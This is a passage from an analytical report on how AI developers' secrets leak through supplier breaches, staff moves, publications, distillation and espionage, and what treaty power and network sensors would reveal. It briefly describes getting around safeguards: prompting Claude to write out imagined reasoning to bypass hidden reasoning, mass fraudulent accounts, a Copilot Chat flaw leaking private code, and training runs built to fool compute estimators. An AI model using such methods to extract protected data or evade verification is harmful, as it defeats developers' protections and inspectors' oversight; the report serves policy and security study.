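Suppliers also look for records of real work. According to a Chinese news item, 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), Mercor has been offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for the internal data of failed or acquired start-ups, including code, emails, chat logs and video meetings. If the item is accurate, a developer can buy realistic office data for far less than it costs to train a model.

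A rival may not need to steal expert data either, because the supplier sells similar services to others. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that developers of open models and large companies are now adopting what Mercor built for the frontier developers, and that what Mercor learns from one group of customers improves its work for the other. Customers' contracts presumably stop Mercor from reselling their datasets, but its staff will remember which kinds of task and grader worked, and this know-how may be worth more than any one dataset.

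### How long the reasoning-model secret lasted

Reasoning models are the best public case for measuring how long a post-training method stays secret. OpenAI was working on the idea privately by November 2023, when press reports described a project called Q*. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

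| Date | Event | What rivals could learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Press reports on Q* | OpenAI might have a new method for mathematics |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | The method works, and more reinforcement learning and longer thinking both help |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek and Alibaba release preview reasoning models | Chinese companies can do it too |
| December 2024 | Google releases an experimental reasoning model | The same approach works at another large company |
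| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and method | Most of a working recipe |

DeepSeek released a preview of R1 about ten weeks after OpenAI's preview of o1, and the full R1 just over four months after OpenAI's preview. The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model using reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek later said that R1's post-training cost about $294,000, not including the cost of V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and its speculative figure for o1 is ten times higher.

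The timing suggests that the more valuable secret was that the method worked. DeepSeek had published its formula for comparing attempts seven months before o1 appeared, so it already had an important part of the method. OpenAI then reported that o1 solved 74 percent of problems in the same competition, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Any competitor could see from this that large gains were available and that the method deserved serious investment. DeepSeek still had to find the right version. It tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through many possible continuations, which outsiders had suspected OpenAI of doing, but dropped both.

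Epoch AI calls this kind of spread a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched. It cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited public information.

The method may have spread quickly for other reasons. DeepSeek may have started work on reasoning well before September 2024, since ten weeks is a short time to plan, run and test a new method from nothing. It also needed a strong base model, and V3 was ready only in December. Copied outputs from OpenAI's models may also have helped, although OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. Buck and Anders report a rumor that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the approach. If that is true, OpenAI misjudged the value of its secret.

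The secret lasted about a year, from the first press reports to DeepSeek's preview. Rivals that needed only proof that the method worked got it when OpenAI released o1. A thief who had learned this in November 2023 could have gained up to ten months over rivals that waited for o1, which is a large gain from one short fact.

No later secret of this kind is known to have lasted longer. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Google announced a similar result two days later. In November DeepSeek released an open-weight model that it said had reached the same standard. Outsiders can't tell whether the three companies used similar methods, but the ability reached an open-weight model in about four months.

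The public record includes only secrets that have come out, so any list of examples is biased toward short-lived ones. Buck and Anders suspect that there are fewer important secrets now than before. A commenter on their post has the impression that companies have kept many from public researchers, and that know-how moves between the leading companies much more than to open-model developers. A secret could therefore stay hidden from a university or a smaller state for years, but only for months from a rival that can hire from the same small pool of researchers. The rate of progress also matters. Epoch AI points out that a follower that learns a method on release day still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing.

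### A project that publishes everything

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization, released its Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, in late 2025. It published the data for every stage of training, the code, and partly trained models saved during training. An outsider can retrain the model without one of its datasets and measure what that dataset contributed. Outsiders can't do this with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because DeepSeek didn't publish the training data.

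According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the tokens. A sixfold gain would equal about 20 months of progress at the threefold annual rate, or 12 months at the sixfold rate. Epoch AI treats the figure as an upper bound on distillation's contribution because Olmo 3's developers also used other methods. In their paper, the developers make the narrower claim that their largest reasoning model is the strongest among those with fully public training, a category that excludes nearly every well-known open-weight model.

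Full disclosure has not prevented Olmo 3 from being competitive with models of similar size, but this doesn't show how useful a frontier developer's data would be, because the largest Olmo 3 model is much smaller than models such as Kimi K2.5. A developer that builds on other companies' models also gets some of the benefit of their private data.

Olmo 3 reduces the value of other companies' secrets because its complete recipe is public. Any company can now start from that recipe, so a thief who steals a data recipe gains only its advantage over the best public one.

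### The argument that data mixes matter little

Buck and Anders doubt that companies have many algorithmic secrets because the gap between open-weight and closed models is small. That small gap is also evidence against the value of secret data mixes. The experiments above offer some support for this. Public web text matched Meta's private data on one test, a small model could be used to find good data proportions for a much larger one, and a tuned mix left little room for improvement.

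The size of the gap between open and closed models is disputed. One commenter thinks open-model developers concentrate on coding and tool use, so their models are much further behind in other areas. He also suspects that they train on test questions more often, which would inflate their scores. But he agrees that the leading companies have few secrets, and credits most of their lead to compute. If open-weight models learned partly from the outputs of closed ones, though, they benefit from the data that the sceptics consider unimportant.

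But developers pay suppliers billions of dollars a year for expert work, which they would hardly do if data made little difference. Most of that money, however, buys new tasks, answers and graders, not better proportions of web text. The sceptics are probably right about the proportions and filters for ordinary pretraining text, since good versions are public and a capable rival can tune its own. Their case is weaker for environments, expert answers and user conversations, which take money, people or customers to recreate. Epoch AI expects that companies with less compute will still have to build environments and do their own reinforcement learning, because copying a stronger model's answers closes only part of the gap.

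### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials before it was discovered a few hours later. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. Mercor was the first victim of the campaign to confirm a breach publicly, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026).

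Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It published samples that appeared to include internal chat messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nolan writes that reports of the hackers also getting customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects are unconfirmed. Kannegieter writes that it is unclear how much training data or information about methods the hackers took.

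Meta paused its work with Mercor and opened an investigation, its spokesman confirmed in a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI continued its projects while checking whether the hackers had reached its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the breach had cost Mercor Meta's business, but still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. By November, Mercor had raised $750 million at double its previous valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

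Meta reportedly worried that the hackers had learned how AI developers run their product development. That knowledge may matter more than the contractors' answers, because a developer's instructions to contractors show which skills it is trying to improve and what its current model gets wrong. A competitor could use the instructions for planning as well as copying.

Meta's reaction is a poor measure of how much developers value their data. Meta owns 49 percent of Scale AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, so it could stop buying from Mercor more easily than other customers could. OpenAI may have feared a leak just as much but decided that stopping work would not undo it. The reactions show at most that several customers preferred to keep receiving new data.

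The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a copy and kept the right to sell it to others. Mercor pays its contractors about that much every 16 hours, and Kannegieter considers the price a great bargain if the files cover a substantial share of Mercor's projects. The low price may reflect doubts about what the files contain, the legal risk to a buyer, or the possibility that competitors would buy the same copy. A government wouldn't share all of those worries, so the price is weak evidence of what the files would be worth to one.

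Kannegieter argues that expert data is a central part of the American lead and that theft from suppliers could help erase that lead. This is plausible for a Chinese company with spare chips and a model slightly behind the leaders, since tasks that have become too easy for the leading models might suit its model well. A company short of chips would have trouble using the stolen tasks, and any buyer would need new ones once its model had mastered them.

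Suppliers were a weak point before the breach. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and its own former executive Eugene Ling, alleging that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. The documents included strategies for a large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). After the breach, plaintiffs in a class action accused Mercor of training its customers' models on material that might belong to other companies, which Mercor strongly disputes. Whatever courts decide about these allegations, a developer that hands its task instructions to a supplier depends on how well that supplier separates its customers, screens its staff and secures its software.

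## How development secrets already get out

An AI developer's secrets can get out when hackers break into a supplier, as they did at Mercor. A rival can also hire the developer's staff, read its papers, download its open-weight models, train on its models' answers or send a spy. Any leak from a treaty sensor would add to what rivals already learn in these ways.

### RAND's survey of theft routes

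For RAND's study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, most of them in security. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. The team described five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a major power's top-priority operation with $1 billion. The experts judged whether each class could use each theft route and whether a defender could reduce the risk. The team combined these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and interviewed eight experts about their reasoning.

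Of the 44 routes in the catalogue, 38 come from RAND's earlier report on protecting model weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching, listening to or questioning people: learning from former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, observing a building from outside, planting recording devices inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. None of these would help a thief steal model weights, but someone may be able to explain an idea in a 30-minute call.

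The experts worried most about human sources, especially employees who give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. They also judged several routes feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tricking staff, former employees, and malicious code in software the company uses. Most of these routes depend on someone at the company making a mistake.

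The leak route most similar to a treaty sensor is the side channel, in which an outsider infers what a machine is doing from physical by-products such as radio emissions, sound or light. The team doesn't report how the experts scored this route. The text cites an appendix for the scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalization, or dividing secrets among separate groups of staff. The defenses the team recommends against each class of attacker are indirect evidence of the scores.

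| Attacker | Resources | Examples of defenses that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Exit procedures for departing staff, sharing research only with teams that need it |
| Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or one employee with access | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behavior |
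| Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Shielded rooms, masking noise against side channels |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work on protected insights |

RAND recommends exit procedures to protect against a lone professional, but adds masking noise only against state-backed groups. This suggests that RAND expects much weaker attackers to exploit departing staff than to use side channels. The ranking is an imperfect guide, because shielded rooms cost far more than exit interviews and might come later for that reason alone.

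Some of the experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that protections against side channels were worth their cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that because insights are so small, side channels are a more realistic threat to them than to weights, particularly when an attacker uses the channel to get the keys or passwords that protect a system.

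The survey is good evidence of what worries security specialists, but it doesn't count actual thefts. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research and one in radio attacks, so its findings on those subjects depend on very few people. Its emphasis on human sources is still convincing because many insights are compact enough for one person to pass on.

### Staff moves and conversation

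A researcher who changes jobs takes ideas, working habits and knowledge of which experiments failed. Datasets and code stay behind unless the researcher copies them. The knowledge moves almost immediately because California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its British staff to such clauses for up to a year, about as long as the reasoning-model secret lasted.

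Departing staff may give away secrets without knowing it because, as RAND's team points out, they don't always recognize which parts of their knowledge are proprietary. Current employees also talk. Buck says he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally volunteer what look like leaks of important proprietary information. He is one well-connected person, so his experience can't show how much leaks overall. But if an outside safety researcher hears this much without trying, a competitor that tries probably hears more.

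Hiring probably spreads secrets among American companies faster than from America to China. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI suspects that pay is part of the reason. Some researchers leave the richest companies for smaller ones, as some have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI, but others move in the opposite direction.

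A foreign rival can't count on hiring the people it wants. Frequent moves between companies in San Francisco show that secrets don't stay in one company, but are weaker evidence that those secrets reach Beijing. A single researcher who returns to China could still bring a valuable idea, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence services knows how often that happens.

Courts do little to slow these transfers. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. The judge dismissed the claims against OpenAI without deciding whether Li had taken the files, which was the subject of xAI's separate case against him.

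Copying files leaves traces on a company's systems. If the engineer had instead remembered a useful technique and described it to his new colleagues, xAI would have had much less evidence to show a court, and perhaps no reason to suspect anything.

### Publications and open-weight releases

Publishing is the fastest way for secrets to get out and the only one the developer fully controls. A paper such as DeepSeek's report on V3 gives every competitor the same technical details on the same day. An open-weight release also gives them a working model, and RAND's team notes that the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

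Companies change their minds about how much to release. Baidu had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favor of open models in 2024, but by April 2026, according to Epoch AI, the company reportedly planned a closed model and talked of offering open versions "eventually". A state's own companies may therefore publish much of what it wants to keep secret, or foreign companies may stop publishing research it finds useful.

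Published research helps rich companies as well as poor ones. Epoch AI points out that the largest developers still follow the academic literature and can copy whatever a smaller competitor publishes. It also finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs. If papers and gossip told them everything they needed to know, they could have skipped most of those experiments. Published methods evidently take a lot of work to adapt, or leave out much of what a developer needs.

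### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. A developer takes a large model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, to reproduce its predictions. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the student gives it a probability *q*. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ *p* × ln(*q*)

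where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A rival that queries a closed model usually sees only the teacher's chosen token, without the probabilities. The sum then reduces to one term, −ln(*q*) for the chosen token, which is the loss developers use to train on any other text. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this kind of copying, but most people use it anyway.

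To copy a skill from a stronger model, a rival writes thousands of prompts that require the skill, collects the stronger model's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes its own pretrained model on the rest. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Distillation transfers much of what a model can do but reveals little about how its developer built it. The copier doesn't learn the architecture, the pretraining data or the run schedule. Distillation also requires the ability to query the model, so a developer can prevent it by keeping the model internal.

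### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had distilled its models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

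| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic described two techniques that get around a developer's precautions. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces examples of reasoning even when a company hides the model's real reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that copies this way can start learning from a competitor's new model within a day of its release.

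The amount of data obtained matters more than the number of companies. Epoch AI writes that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. It cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the data would have cost about $1.5 million.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only about 1.2 billion tokens at the same length, and there were less than a fifth as many of them as the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1. The traffic Anthropic found therefore can't explain much of DeepSeek's general ability, though a small number of well-chosen grading tasks could have helped. DeepSeek may also have copied from other companies' models or through accounts Anthropic didn't find.

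Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account details and information from other companies. It said some of the details matched particular DeepSeek researchers and the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The accusation may still be true, and its level of detail counts in its favor.

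CNN asked the three companies for comment, but its report included no reply from them (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's accusation either. Later, in July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. The Chinese government insisted that the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Independent researchers also objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

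In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation. China's commerce ministry called the advisory's allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies also use, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

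The ministry is right that American companies also distill competitors' models. Musk admitted in court this year that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models (Tishler, 2026, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). But the defense that everyone distills is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese companies progressed independently, unless copying contributed little to their progress.

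It is also unclear whether distillation is legally theft. American law lets a company buy a rival's product and take it apart to see how it works, and a distiller can argue that it did much the same with a public service. But Tishler cites a case in which a competitor's software collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held that collecting so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The distillers' breach of the sellers' terms of use might strengthen a claim, but Tishler knows of no published decision that settles the question.

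### What copying saves and what it can't replace

Epoch AI studied the results of DeepSeek training smaller models on R1's outputs. The smaller models were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained. The table below gives their scores on AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
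|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's skill on MATH but lost nearly all of it on GPQA, a four-choice test on which guessing would score 25 percent. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by several times on GPQA and by hundreds of times or more on MATH. A developer that advertised only its MATH result would therefore seem to have closed a much larger gap than it had.

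Epoch AI weakly concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability across many skills several-fold. Some of that evidence comes from the small "mini" models that OpenAI distills from its larger ones. The mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters, yet people who compared answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

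By the earlier formula, a threefold saving equals a year of ordinary progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about seven months if it improves sixfold. Either gain is larger than most stolen techniques would give a rival. A distiller can also repeat the process with each new model its competitor sells, so its advantage doesn't expire the way the advantage from a single stolen technique does.

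Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. If copying cut the compute needed to a third, the developer would still have less than a third of the competitor's effective compute. Capabilities are also harder to transfer to smaller student models, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and the leading companies can reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

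A more basic limit of distillation is that a model trained only on another model's finished answers gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes, so a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Copying can help with this too, since Anthropic says distillers use Claude to generate tasks as well as answers, but the follower must still supply the chips.

Distillers also collect far less data than a model learns from in pretraining. MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would be less than 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distillation mainly replaces expensive post-training work, and a company without a good pretrained model would gain little from it.

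### Insiders and hackers

Espionage is the only covert way to get a complete training pipeline or task bank. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took about 14,000 pages, far more than anybody could remember. A thief can copy such files in minutes but still needs engineers and chips to use them, and Ding apparently had neither.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a capable intelligence service might train its own people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs, then wait for a company to hire them. These agents would have the same access as other employees and might never need to hack anything. Limiting each employee to their own team's secrets reduces the damage an agent can do.

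Hackers can also steal secrets from conversations. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The breach would be minor if only the weights needed protecting, but researchers' discussions may contain the most useful part of a recipe.

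Breaking in needn't be very expensive. RAND reports prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Attackers can also get information without exploiting software. In an experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers posing as intruders saw sensitive information on desks or screens in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. Those were ordinary companies in 2016, and AI developers are presumably more careful now.

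AI tools are creating new ways for secrets to leak. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest code from a secret project to an employee who has no permission to see it. In 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub's assistant, Copilot Chat, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects.

How much states have stolen from AI developers is unknown. Victims may not notice a theft, and those who do have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The known cases probably overrepresent careless thieves, so Ding's lack of success doesn't show that espionage seldom succeeds.

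### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, and its April essay described the lag as roughly constant. The lag reflects every route by which secrets get out, along with the followers' own research. It measures how long an ability takes to become available to everyone. A company that hires the right person may learn the method behind that ability much sooner, and open-weight developers may match the ability without ever learning the method.

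Distillation makes the second possibility likely, so the four-month lag probably understates how far behind the followers' methods are. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a typical follower needs by a factor of three, which is equivalent to about seven months to a year of progress. Without it, that follower might be roughly a year behind. Part of that gap would come from having fewer chips, so the gap in methods alone could be anywhere from a few months to a year.

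Buck estimates that an insider's private information is worth 2.5 months of foresight, but his estimate concerns information that helps him make AI safer. He ranks insiders' knowledge of safety training first, their knowledge of new models' abilities second and algorithms last. A competitor might well reverse that order.

The estimate is also relative to what Buck already hears, which is a lot. Someone outside the industry would gain more from a job at one of these companies, and a rival company with good contacts might gain less. The estimate leaves out the time needed to act on information. One reader of his post adds that seeing a company's results is less useful than being able to run experiments there, which is as true for a spy as for a safety researcher. Buck expects the insider's advantage to grow if AI speeds up AI research, because much more progress would then happen in two months.

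Some secrets may last far longer than either figure. Another reader, who believes companies have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, writes that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. That reader can't reconcile this with how little open-weight models lag, and suggests that distillation may help those models more than Buck thinks, that the models may be worse than they look, or that the secrets may not matter much.

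The first explanation fits the evidence best. Epoch AI's several-fold saving is large enough to hide a substantial difference in methods, and the distilled versions of R1 show that a good score on one test can hide weakness on another. If this explanation is right, some important secrets have lasted a long time, but their owners pass on part of the benefit whenever they sell access to a model trained with them.

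## What power and network sensors would add

The simplest treaty sensors would measure only how much electricity a data center uses or how much data crosses its boundary, so they would pass on none of a developer's know-how, unlike staff moves, papers, stolen files and copied answers. Researchers have also proposed devices that read the data itself, and a host state has more reason to worry about those.

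### The proposed instruments

Inspectors first need to know where the AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose adding seals that reveal tampering. They expect most such seals not to affect the host's secrecy, since a broken seal shows only that somebody has opened or altered something.

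The next task is to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart approach this through compute accounting, in which the host keeps a record of its chips' work and the inspecting party checks how much computing the record leaves unexplained. If the unexplained computing is too little for a banned training run, the site passes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using power meters to help estimate how much computing the site did in total. It also proposes network taps, which copy data as it passes along a cable, and secure computers that rerun random samples of the declared work to check the host's claims.

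Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the network itself. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep fast connections to one another but have only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry answers to users but would be too slow for several groups to train one large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to confirm the limit was in place, but they wouldn't need to examine the host's code.

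The instruments differ in what they send out of the building. Each fingerprint in the table is a short code that is calculated from data but doesn't reveal it.

| Instrument | What leaves the building | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Site power meter | A curve of total electricity use | What the chips are calculating |
| Traffic-volume meter | The amount of data going in and out | The content of the data |
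| Network tap with fingerprinting | A stream of fingerprints | The data, although the tap reads it |
| Seals and cameras | Signs of tampering, and possibly images | Models, data and code, if the cameras can't film screens |
| Protected checking room | A verdict on each sample | The samples, the model and the code |

### From a power reading to a compute estimate

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts for computing throughout 90 days. Assume that each accelerator, or AI chip, uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and switches, so the site has about 71,000 of them. If each can perform at most 10^15 FLOP a second and averages 35 percent of that, the total is

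(100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW) × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

By the formula C = 6ND, that is enough to train a model with one trillion active parameters on 32 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion on 16 trillion tokens. The meter would give the same reading in both cases.

The 35 percent is a guess, and the table shows how the results change with it. The last two columns use the range from the earlier discussion of model size, 20 to about 1,900 training tokens per parameter.

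| Utilization | Compute over 90 days | Active parameters at 20 tokens each | Active parameters at 1,900 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 trillion | 110 billion |
| 35% | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 130 billion |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 trillion | 160 billion |

Doubling the utilization doubles the compute estimate but raises the estimated size by only about 40 percent, far less than the gap between the last two columns. A more accurate power meter would therefore do little to narrow the range of possible sizes.

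An observer may also get the compute estimate wrong by misjudging the chips' age or the number format they used, since many chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The estimate also includes all the computing done at the site, so if a third of the chips were serving users, at most about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would remain for training.

Harack and colleagues think aggregate power data can still support accurate compute estimates. A small test with two older Nvidia chips gives some idea of the accuracy. An estimator that used only power readings was typically off by about 13 percent, and adding measurements of memory activity and traffic between the chips to the same formula made it slightly less accurate. Training runs designed to fool the estimator raised the typical error to about 25 percent, and the most deceptive configuration hid 41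 percent of its FLOPs. The tester had calibrated the estimator on similar runs and used readings from the chips' own sensors, so an inspector with only a meter at the edge of a site would probably do worse.

Errors of this size matter for the treaty as well as for the host's secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty bans undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the host can account for 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP of permitted work. At 35 percent utilization, only about 0.14 × 10^26 FLOP remains unexplained, far too little for a banned run. At 50 percent, almost 10^26 remains, nearly enough for one. The inspecting party would then want to know the site's real utilization, which is more sensitive than its power use because it shows how well the host's cluster software works. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization as an open research problem. Solving it would spare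 hosts from disclosing their own figure.

### What traffic volume adds

Traffic volume could help distinguish training from serving users, since a site that trains one model by itself has little reason to send out a steady stream of data. It could also reveal how busy a developer's service is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a service that streams its answers token by token adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each token. At that rate, a site that sent out a trillion tokens a day would produce about 200 terabytes of traffic daily. A competitor who knew the format could estimate the number of tokens from the traffic, then use the published price to roughly estimate revenue.

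A host could blur that figure by putting several tokens in each packet. But a traffic meter could still expose sales figures, a commercial secret that a developer might care about more than its compute total.

Researchers disagree about how well outside readings can show what a site is doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and running models among the things inspectors could verify now or soon, but its methods include audits with some access to the company, which makes the task much easier. Harack and colleagues write that even detailed power data from equipment inside a data center can't yet reliably identify the type of work, whether or not the host is trying to hide it. Scher and Thiergart also expect it to be difficult to classify work from power data alone when a state wants to cheat, though they think temporary access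 to the code could make it feasible.

### Which secrets the readings reveal

The following table assumes hourly readings of a whole site's power and traffic, with no access to the content of the traffic.

| Secret | What a rival could infer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Readily inferred, roughly | Power limits how many chips can run, but their type and utilization are uncertain |
| Run schedule | Readily inferred at a site that mainly trains | A long run keeps power high for weeks, and its start and end stand out |
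| Model size | Partly inferred | Compute limits the product of parameters and tokens, so many sizes fit |
| Architecture | Out of reach | Very different designs can draw the same power |
| Data mix | Out of reach | The chips do the same arithmetic on good text as on junk |
| Reward design | Out of reach | Power use doesn't depend on why a grader gives an answer a high score |

At a site that also serves users, the daily rise and fall in demand could hide the start of a training run, so a rival might infer only part of the schedule. Long sensor records might also suggest how much time a developer gives to reinforcement learning, because the chips alternate between generating attempts and learning from them. This would show a rival how the developer was using its compute, though the tasks and graders would remain secret.

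The secrets a meter reveals most easily are useful mainly for planning. They would give a rival none of the material needed to copy the model.

### A compute total beside a test score

A compute total becomes more revealing when a rival can compare it with the model's performance. Suppose the readings show that a developer trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company in the inspecting state needed 6 × 10^26 to reach the same scores. The inspecting state could conclude that the developer had found a way to get the same performance with a third of the compute. It wouldn't know the method, but proof that such a large gain was possible could be a valuable clue, as with OpenAI's first reasoning model.

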